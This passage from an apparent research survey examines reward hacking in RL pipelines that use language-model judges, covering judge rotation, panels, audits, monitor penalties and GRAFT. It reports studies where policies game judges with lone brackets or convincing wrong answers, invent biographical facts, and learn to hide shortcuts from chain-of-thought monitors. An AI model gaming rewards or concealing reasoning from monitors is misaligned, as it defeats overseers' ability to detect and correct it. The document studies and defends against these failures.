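A critic can also learn to separate good from bad examples by a superficial feature. Wang (2026) ran into this problem in *TraceForge* while training a generator to write the reasoning behind another model's answers in the style of the Qwen models. A critic learned to tell the generated reasoning from real Qwen reasoning, and its verdicts were then used to train the generator.

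Wang first used a critic smaller than the generator. Within a few hundred steps it had learned shortcuts. It still scored well on held-out pairs, presumably because they contained the same superficial differences as the training pairs, but the generator could learn nothing useful from it. Wang then used a critic at least as large as the generator and stopped its initial training once it rated real reasoning only moderately above generated reasoning.

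After five rounds of joint training, a separate judge gave the generated reasoning an average probability of 0.68 of being real, up from 0.54. Real reasoning scored 0.66. When the critic picked the best of four attempts, the average rose to 0.82. Because this is well above the score for real reasoning, the critic and the judge probably favor some of the same typical features.

Wang reports the smaller critic's failure in a few sentences, without measurements or a controlled comparison of sizes, so the report is a useful warning but doesn't establish how large a critic must be. A more direct test is whether the policy improves on an audit that the critic never influences. Developers of a pipeline would need to run that test after each component update, because retraining a critic or checker also changes the judge's input.

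## Rotating and combining evaluators

Developers can't always find an evaluator's flaws in time to train them away, so they can use several evaluators and hope each catches what the others miss. With a panel, developers send every answer to all the evaluators and combine their verdicts. Random rotation draws one evaluator for each prompt, while scheduled replacement uses one evaluator for a stretch of training and then switches to another. Developers can also keep the same evaluator and change the criteria it applies.

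### What each rule rewards

Suppose a pipeline has four judges. One of them accepts a lone bracket as an answer, and all four accept a convincing arithmetic mistake. The table shows the average reward under different rules if acceptance is worth 1. The last column assumes that each judge accepts 90% of correct answers, independently of the others.

| Rule | Pattern that fools one judge | Pattern that fools all four | Correct answer |
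|---|---|---|---|
| All four must accept | 0 | 1 | 0.66 |
| At least three must accept | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Average of the four verdicts | 0.25 | 1 | 0.90 |
| One judge drawn at random | 0.25 | 1 | 0.90 |

The bracket earns the full reward a quarter of the time under random rotation and never under unanimity, but unanimity also gives no reward to a third of correct answers. The arithmetic mistake earns the full reward under every rule, so rotation reduces exposure only to flaws that the judges don't share. Rotation gives the same expected reward as averaging all four verdicts and needs one judge call per answer instead of four, but the reward is noisier.

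Cutting exposure to a quarter could matter a great deal. In the main runs of *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, patterns with an exposure below about two rewards per step never became common. A pattern that earned six rewards per step from one judge would earn 1.5 if that judge were rotated with three others. This is an inference, because the paper did not test rotation. Rotation also exposes the policy to four judges' flaws instead of one judge's, though each flaw gets a quarter of the exposure.

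GRPO's advantage calculation suggests that rotating judges would protect least on hard prompts. Suppose one of the eight answers in a group is the bracket. If no honest answer passes, the bracket's advantage is 2.47 when the pipeline draws the fooled judge. With any other judge, all eight answers score zero and the policy learns nothing, so the average advantage is +0.62 and training would still reinforce the bracket. If three honest answers pass, the bracket's advantage is 0.94 with the fooled judge and −0.72 with the others. The average is then −0.31, so training would suppress the bracket.

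Replacing judges on a schedule looks riskier than drawing them at random, because a pattern that fools the current judge earns reward every time until that judge is replaced. If the policy learns to write only that pattern, the next judge rejects every answer and training stalls.

### Which flaws judges share

Real judges share some simple exploits and not others. The audit in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* measured how often judges accepted two strings as complete answers to mathematics problems:

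| Judge | Lone opening bracket | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69% | 86% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 63% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13% | 37% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 1.5% |
| xVerify-0.5B | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% |

A pipeline that drew one of these six judges at random would accept the bracket about 38% of the time and the opener about 32%. That is much better than relying on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but much worse than relying on xVerify. Random rotation therefore makes most sense when developers don't know which judge is best. If they know, they can use that judge alone or include it in a panel that must agree unanimously, since such a panel can't accept a string more often than its strictest member.

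### A unanimous panel and convincing mistakes

Panels of evaluators have more trouble catching wrong answers that look right. In July 2026, Zhou tested a panel of judges from three model families on wrong answers that a Qwen3-4B policy gave before and after training on its own judgments. The last row of the table shows what the panel would have accepted if the judges' errors had been independent.

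| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| All three must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |
| All three, if errors were independent | 23.9% | 47.2% |

These figures come from the run with the smallest increase. Averaged over three runs, the panel's acceptance rate rose from 43.6% to 65.1%. In the run shown, the panel accepted almost as many wrong answers as Llama did alone, so the other two judges added little protection. Only Qwen's verdicts had influenced the training, yet judges from the other families also accepted the mistakes. After self-play, all three judges newly accepted 255 wrong answers. For 117 of these, no judge had accepted the policy's earlier answer to the same question.

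Zhou then used the unanimous verdict of the three-judge panel as the training reward. The panel's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 41.2% to 73.3%, while the policy's accuracy did not change. A larger Qwen judge that was not part of the reward also accepted more wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%, which indicates that the policy had learned to make mistakes that convinced judges in general.

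A panel can still be better than its members. On programming problems, before any training against judges, the strictest of three judges accepted 25.7% of wrong programs, while a panel that required all three to accept let through 16.4%. The panel's rate was 2.4 times what it would have been if the judges' errors were independent.

### Why voting preserves a shared flaw

Zhou also proves a limit on every voting rule under which an extra acceptance never lowers the reward, including unanimity, majority voting and averaging. If a wrong answer convinces every judge, such a rule must give it the highest reward available, because no other answer can have more acceptances. A rule that withheld the reward would have to reject answers because every judge accepted them, so it would also reject the clearest correct answers.

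The proof also shows how training can make a panel worse. This part assumes that the judges all respond to how plausible an answer looks, that a more plausible answer is never less likely to convince any of them, and that their errors are otherwise independent. If training makes wrong answers more plausible, the false-positive rate can't fall, whichever of these rules is used, and it will usually rise.

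Suppose each of three judges accepts 90% of plausible wrong answers and 30% of implausible ones. If half of the wrong answers are plausible, a single judge accepts 60% of them and a panel that must agree unanimously accepts 38%. If training makes all of them plausible, the single judge accepts 90% and the panel accepts 73%. The panel is stricter in both cases, but its acceptance rate nearly doubles.

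The judges in the experiment tended to accept the same wrong answers, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.38. This fits the assumption but doesn't prove that one signal explains the correlations. A lone bracket, for example, fools some judges without looking plausible. The assumption also fails for a judge that commits to its own answer first, because its verdict depends on whether the answer it is judging matches its own. Adding an evaluator that works differently, such as a program or an independent solver, should therefore help more than asking another model the same question.

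### How much another judge adds

Shared errors also limit what developers gain by averaging scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of judges:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

Here *J* is the actual number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Four judges count as four if their errors are independent and as one if their errors are identical. In one test of real reward models, a panel of four counted as about 1.5, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56. At that correlation, adding more judges would never raise the count above 1.8. The panel's true count may be somewhat higher, because the test used another model's scores as a proxy for true quality, and that model's errors look like errors shared by the whole panel.

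Afrin and Shihab also bound how far the panel's average score can overstate the quality of the answer it ranks highest among *K* candidates. Apart from any constant error on the prompt, the bound is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log K}{J_{\text{eff}}}}$$

Going from one judge to an effective 1.5 judges lowers this bound by 18%. Going from four candidates to eight raises log *K* by half, which cancels the gain. A training run compares far more than eight answers, though the bound doesn't cover a policy whose answers change in response to the scores.

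The researchers used up to five reward models to choose the best of 32 answers from a very small language model on each of 120 mathematics problems. Averaging the scores of all five selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using one reward model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain average. Only about 3% of the candidate answers were correct, so the results are weak evidence about stronger models.

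As with Bukharin and colleagues' pair of reward models, disagreement can't reveal an error that every judge shares. Only outside evidence can.

Afrin and Shihab summarize earlier work on reward-model ensembles, published in 2023 and 2024. They report that ensembles often reduced reward hacking, especially when their members already differed before being fine-tuned as reward models, but that policies could still exploit flaws all the members shared.

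### Judges that share a doubt

Judges can also share a tendency to reject correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. With lenient judges, the policy learned to answer every question, so the researchers made the judges stricter. In the main comparison, the stricter judges accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

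The strict judges rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The policy correctly answered only twelve such questions among the 750 in the training set, and one judge rejected eleven of those answers. On questions outside the training set, the Llama policy trained with this judge refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the policy named most of them correctly.

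A majority vote of five judges hardly helped. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two policies refused 85% and 95% of the questions about former capitals that they could previously answer. The judges came from different developers but tended to reject the same correct answers. In a comparison of four of them, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases.

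Making such errors rarer may not reduce the harm in proportion. The researchers copied one judge's rejections, then set the verdicts on the twelve answers by hand. The Llama policy refused 31% of the unseen capitals when the grader rejected none of the twelve, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all twelve. If rotation replaced constant rejection with occasional rejection, the policy might still refuse much of the category.

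Voting worked better when the votes came from the policy itself. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question and treated the most common one as correct if at least 20 samples agreed. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. With this reward, the policies refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about capitals and, on average, did about as well on new questions as policies trained with the real answers. The method needs short answers that a program can compare, plus a small labeled sample to check the cutoff. In one of six combinations of policy and dataset, a cutoff of 20 was too low, and the policy answered too many questions it was likely to get wrong.

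### Alternating evaluators during training

Few published experiments test rotation. The closest is by Egashira and colleagues, who alternated a flawed verifier with a perfect one on sums of decimal numbers. In cases where the flawed verifier alone made progress level off too early, using the perfect verifier at every tenth step mostly fixed the problem. In cases where the flawed verifier alone made accuracy collapse, using the perfect verifier at every tenth step only slowed the collapse, and using it at every second step was needed to prevent it.

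In most cases, the policy kept exploiting the flawed verifier, and that verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 1. The policy learned to include the pattern that triggered the flaw alongside correct work, so its answers passed both verifiers. Once every answer earned full reward from the flawed verifier, the steps that used it provided no training signal, and only the steps that used the perfect verifier still improved the policy. This result supports mixing in a reliable check, but it is little evidence for rotating several flawed judges, because no step would then be guaranteed to reward correct work.

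*AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training agents that use tools, includes a weaker form of rotation. It picks the judge's instructions at random for each call so that a policy can't adapt to a fixed prompt, but its description includes no test of whether this works. The same model still judges every answer, so any flaw in the judge that doesn't depend on the prompt's wording remains. The judge is also meant mainly for evaluating finished models.

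Changing a judge's instructions can greatly change how strict it is. Zhou had Llama-3.1-8B choose the best of 16 programs for each problem. Its acceptance rate for the chosen programs was 11 percentage points below their true success rate under a strict instruction and 72 points above it under a lenient one. If a judge evaluates two answers to the same question under different instructions, the wrong answer may win only because its instructions were more lenient.

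Drawing one evaluator per prompt rather than per answer avoids much of this noise. Suppose a lenient evaluator accepts 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, while a strict evaluator accepts 60% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the pipeline draws an evaluator separately for each answer, a wrong answer beats a correct one 7.3% of the time. If the same evaluator scores both answers, this happens 2.5% of the time.

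*Checking the Checkers* reports that random errors only slow learning, and the same is probably true of the remaining noise. But rotation doesn't make a systematic flaw random. A bracket that fools one judge in four still earns more than one that fools none, and the policy can learn that difference.

The same reasoning applies to checkers and retrievers, although there is even less evidence for them. Switching between two search engines would halve the reward for a claim supported by a misleading page if only one engine finds the page, but would not change the reward if both do.

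### Changing the criteria instead of the judge

*DR Tulu*, the research agent whose citation reward several later systems copied, also changes its rubric throughout training. Before training, a language model searches the web for each question and uses the results to write initial criteria, which stay in use throughout. At every training step, the rubric writer reads the question, the existing criteria and all the policy's current answers, including the retrieved evidence. It then adds criteria to reward strengths that the rubric doesn't yet cover, such as a newly discovered fact, and to penalize faults.

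The judge scores every answer on each criterion. The training code drops any added criterion on which all the answers get the same score, because that criterion can't affect which answers GRPO reinforces. It ranks the rest by how widely their scores vary and keeps the top ones, up to a fixed number. For example, the code drops a criterion for mentioning a certain study if all eight answers in a group mention it, but ranks that criterion near the top if only four do.

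This stops the policy from earning points for something it always does. However, once every answer contains the same exploit, a criterion against that exploit gives them all the same score, and the code removes the criterion. The rubric writer's instructions also exclude criteria that apply equally to every answer. The system can therefore correct an exploit only while some answers still avoid it. Removing a criterion once the fault has vanished could also let the fault return, at least until the rubric writer detects it again.

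Over 2,500 steps of training, average benchmark scores were up to two points lower without the added criteria, and the difference grew as training continued. The source of the initial criteria made a similar difference. After 500 steps, criteria based on web searches gave an average score of 56.7, compared with 55.6 for criteria written from a model's memory and 54.8 for one general rubric.

These comparisons measured answer quality, not reward hacking. The direct evidence on hacking comes from a small demonstration in which the developers trained a model on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation. The initial rubric only required the answer to mention the first paper on the subject. Some answers contained irrelevant Python code, which this rubric didn't penalize. With evolving criteria, the rubric writer added a penalty for such code, and the code became less common.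 One request is too little to show that the method would catch subtler exploits.

The developers also found that the models with the highest training reward did not always score best on outside benchmarks. They suggest that a policy may learn the training judge's preferences. New criteria would not prevent this, because the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores answers on all of them.

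## Auditing the pipeline and penalizing detected exploits

A rising reward doesn't show whether the policy is getting better at the task or exploiting a component. To find out, developers can measure each component's weaknesses before training, log every component's verdicts during training, compare the reward with a held-out audit, and then replace one component at a time and rescore the same outputs. Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, mostly on single judges. The recommendation to use all four steps together on a composite pipeline is an inference from those tests.

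### Measuring weaknesses before training

Developers first estimate the exposure of each known pattern from how often each component accepts it and how often the starting policy writes it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tested this step on single judges. Exposure predicted which pattern would be exploited first and roughly when exploitation would start. In all nine runs where the pattern predicted in advance was the correct one, exploitation started within the predicted range of steps.

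The sampling takes little compute, since the researchers' 4,000 answers were about 5% of what one training run produced. If a pattern never appears in such a sample, its true rate is probably below 0.075% (the 95% upper limit), so with 256 answers per step it would earn fewer than 0.2 rewards per step even if the judge always accepted it. That is about a tenth of the lowest exposure at which any pattern spread rapidly in the main runs. But the estimate covers only patterns on the developers' list, and only the start of training.

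In a composite pipeline, developers would also need to measure how closely the judge follows each component, as Shah and colleagues did with their faulty record of internet standards.

### Component scores that move apart

During training, a log of each component's scores can reveal a problem that the total reward hides. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, provide an example. They trained Qwen3-4B to write one-paragraph biographies. In their pipeline, one model extracts claims, a second checks them against the person's Wikipedia article, and a third rates the writing. Apart from a penalty for overly simple sentences, the reward is

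$$R = w\,\min\!\left(\frac{n}{15},\,1\right) + \frac{n_T}{n} + q$$

where *n* is the number of claims, *n*<sub>T</sub> is the number that Wikipedia supports, *q* is the quality rating from 0 to 1, and *w* is the weight for detail.

The weight *w* determines whether inventing facts increases the reward. Suppose a biography makes five true claims and the policy adds ten false ones. The sum of the first two terms stays at 1.33 if *w* is 1, but rises from 1.67 to 2.33 if *w* is 2. The table shows what the policy learned with each weight, averaged over ten runs and measured on people outside the training set.

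| Policy | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Trained with a detail weight of 1 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Trained with a detail weight of 2 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

With the higher weight, the policy filled its biographies with plausible but false dates, names and places. The total rose from 0.96 to 1.46 even when the researchers counted detail only once. A developer watching the total alone would have seen an improvement and missed that correctness, which was scored separately, fell by half.

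People who reviewed 25 of the biographies agreed with 88.5% of the checker's verdicts. The checker rejected most of the invented claims, but the formula rewarded the policy for making them.

### Finding the component at fault

A log doesn't show whether the verdicts are right. If the share of supported claims rises, the policy may be making fewer false claims or may have found claims that the checker wrongly accepts. Developers therefore need a held-out audit of the same outputs.

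Mahmoud and colleagues' reference panel was such an audit. The panel's reward differed from the training reward only in the verifier, so any gap between the two came from the verifier. Because their pipeline had only one evaluator, one comparison was enough to detect the problem and locate it.

When a pipeline has several components, developers would have to replace them one at a time to find which one inflates the reward. Suppose a pipeline gives 200 answers an average reward of 0.80, while experts using the same scale give them 0.50. Developers replace only the checker with a stronger one, and the average falls to 0.56. They then restore the old checker, replace the retriever, rerun the later stages, and get 0.77. The checker is probably the main source of the excess reward. The two drops need not add up to the full gap between the pipeline's average and the experts', because a stronger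 checker may also catch errors that begin with the retriever.

If no component swap makes much difference, the reward formula may be at fault. In the biography pipeline, replacing the checker would have changed little, but recalculating the reward with a lower weight for detail would have exposed the problem.

A small change after a swap can also mean that the old and new components share a flaw. In a coding task, Wong and colleagues penalized a policy whenever a language model, Qwen3 235B, flagged its answer as reward hacking. Over the first three runs, this monitor's accuracy fell by 43%. The researchers then gave the same answers to three models not used in training, and their accuracy was also 30% to 34% lower. Comparing any of these models with the original monitor would have greatly understated the damage. Known answers or human graders are a safer reference where developers can get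 them.

### The self-internalization gap

Grading every criterion with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no outside evaluator. This signal, which they call the self-internalization gap, measures how much the policy's ordinary answers differ from the ones it writes when it can read the rubric.

For each of 300 test questions, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers. They then calculated how probable the same policy considers each answer with the rubric in its input and without it:

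$$\Delta = \text{average of } (\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}})$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If an answer has an ℓ of −0.60 with the rubric and −0.85 without it, the gap is −0.25, so each token is about 22% less probable on average without the rubric. The gap is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it.

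In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. The timing of the peaks is better evidence than this correlation, since any two measures that rise together for most of a run will correlate strongly. With the weak verifier, the gap came closest to zero partway through training and then leveled off or reversed. In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so developers relying on it would have had no reason to stop earlier. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

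Developers could therefore track the gap and keep the checkpoint where the gap is closest to zero. But tracking the gap can't detect a bad rubric. With the strong verifier, the gap was still narrowing at the end of training, even though judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers.

### When the detector joins the reward

Once developers can detect an exploit, they may want to penalize it. The detector, or monitor, then becomes another intermediate evaluator, and its errors affect the reward. Exploits it misses earn more reward than those it catches, so training favors the missed ones.

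In Wong and colleagues' coding task, the policy gets 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, and it loses 3 points if the monitor flags the answer. A loophole lets it pass every time without solving the problem. If the monitor flags 90% of these exploits, each averages 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time, so if the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, each averages 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points, which is more than the exploit. But if the policy finds a version of the exploit that the monitor catches only half the time, that version averages 2.0 points, more than an honest attempt.

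Random monitor errors don't give a policy a pattern to exploit. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and erred at random. These suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors with the same or higher measured accuracy. The policy could learn what the real monitors tended to miss, much as the policy in Egashira and colleagues' study learned a verifier's systematic errors.

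OpenAI researchers reported a similar problem in *CoT Monitoring* (2025). They used a language model to monitor another model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and found that this detected reward hacking far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Adding the monitor to the reward helped when they optimized lightly. With more optimization, the monitored model could keep hacking without revealing it in its reasoning.

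### A penalty that reached the reasoning by accident

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* described a similar effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

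In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes two more results from the report. Solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

If the 26% rise is in the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop would then mostly reflect less discussion of shortcuts, not fewer shortcuts. A developer who relied on the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working.

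In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa use the incident to illustrate why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward removes the direct pressure to hide shortcuts, but Wong and colleagues cite evidence that penalizing outputs alone can also make reasoning less revealing.

### Comparing penalties and screening

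Wong and colleagues' study, published in November 2026, compared ways of using a monitor during training. It used two kinds of monitor: a language model that reads the answer, and a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. The policy wrote no reasoning before its answers. Most comparisons used the coding task, with ten runs per setup.

| Change to the training | Effect on hacking | Cost or limit |
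|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty above a cutoff score | Most runs still hacked | Solved fewer problems than a policy trained without the loophole |
| Lower penalty or less sensitive monitor | No reduction | The policy hacked despite occasional penalties |
| Penalty proportional to the probe's score, at double weight | Less hacking | 40% of runs degenerated into wrong answers |
| Dropping flagged answers from the update (screening) | The policy's activations did not shift to evade the probe, but some runs still hacked | No benefit with a language-model monitor |
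| Easier training problems, no monitor | 60% of runs hacked, compared with 100% on hard problems | Needs a supply of easier problems |

A monitor has to affect the reward enough that hacking no longer raises the total. But if the monitor dominates the reward, the policy may mainly learn to satisfy the monitor.

Accuracy before training poorly predicted which monitor would work. Four language models scored about the same as monitors on a fixed test, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. Policies trained with the most capable monitor, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of new problems, while those trained with Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. Letting the monitor reason before judging helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 less accurate by the end of training.

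The researchers then combined the most promising changes and tested them on the biographies and a medical task. They made the monitors more sensitive and replaced some hard training problems with easier ones. They also used a stronger model for the language-model monitor and replaced penalties with screening for the probe monitor.

In the medical task, patients' questions suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. An answer earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. The improved language-model monitor cut the rate of agreeing with wrong suggestions by 23.2 percentage points without lowering accuracy compared with unmonitored training. The improved probe cut the rate by 22.4 points but lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Both reduced hacking to the level of a policy trained without the loophole.

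On the biographies, the improved language-model monitor cut hacking by 86.2 points, which practically eliminated it. The improved probe cut it by only 9 points, partly because it caught 68% of hacks in a test before training but about 30% of those that emerged during training. Even with the language-model monitor, the policy's correctness score was 0.32, compared with 0.49 when it was trained with the lower weight for detail. Changing the reward formula therefore worked better than penalizing detected hacks.

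Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed hacking without some loss of performance. They knew every loophole in advance and used examples of the hacks to set some of the monitors' cutoffs. Developers facing an unknown exploit would have neither advantage. The study also covers only one 4-billion-parameter policy.

### Removing what the flagged answers taught

Developers can also use a monitor without letting it affect the reward. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced GRAFT, which confines what the policy learns from flagged answers to parameters that developers later delete. GRAFT builds on gradient routing, a method from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) for controlling which parts of a model each training example changes.

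The researchers freeze the original model and add two small sets of new parameters, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. The policy generates answers with both adapters active. Answers that the monitor flags update only the forget adapter, at double strength, and all other answers update both. The researchers remove the forget adapter after training. Flagged and unflagged exploits receive the same reward, so evading the monitor doesn't increase the policy's reward.

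GRAFT also leaves flagged answers out of the average that GRPO compares answers with. Suppose a group of eight contains four flagged exploits and one honest solution, each with a reward of 1, and three wrong answers with a reward of 0. The usual average is 0.625, so the honest solution is only 0.375 above it. The average of the four unflagged answers is 0.25, which puts the honest solution 0.75 above it and each wrong answer 0.25 below. The retain adapter therefore gets a stronger push toward honest solutions.

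Alongside the main task, the researchers train the retain adapter by itself on separate tasks without known exploits. This helps the model keep working after they remove the forget adapter.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles in an environment with three known kinds of exploit, and the monitor could detect only one. Penalizing that kind eliminated it, but the policy then used another kind in about 26% of its answers. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacking. With GRAFT, the policy used the detectable exploit in up to 38% of its answers during training. Removing the forget adapter brought hacking of every kind close to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When the researchers trained both adapters on every answer and then removed one, the model still hacked in about 22% of cases, so the reduction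 depended on routing the updates.

The undetectable exploits disappeared too, which is harder to explain because unflagged answers also update the retain adapter. One explanation is that the policy learned the detectable exploit first, so an undetectable exploit then earned no more reward than the answers around it, and training did little to reinforce it. This can't explain all the results, because in some smaller experiments the policy kept producing undetectable exploits throughout training, yet removing the forget adapter still reduced them.

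Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts contained reward hacking, and the simulated monitor identified only a fifth of those. When a prompt told the fine-tuned model to exploit the grading, it did so on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for both the original model and a model trained only on honest attempts. Without such a prompt, GRAFT had no clear advantage over most of the alternatives. The researchers ran each method once, and this experiment involved no reinforcement learning.

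GRAFT can fail if the policy comes to write only exploits, because there are then no honest answers left to reinforce. Useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter and be lost with it, and GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a penalty did. Training the retain adapter separately made no significant difference for Qwen3-8B, but leaving out the separate training reduced task performance to almost zero in two of six toy environments with a 135-million-parameter model.

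The reinforcement learning experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters, single-response tasks, and simple rule-based monitors with known blind spots. Ward and colleagues also chose environments where penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often GRAFT would be the better choice. In a composite pipeline, a monitor could flag disagreement between a component and a stronger replacement, but they did not test such a monitor, or any monitor based on a language model, in reinforcement learning.
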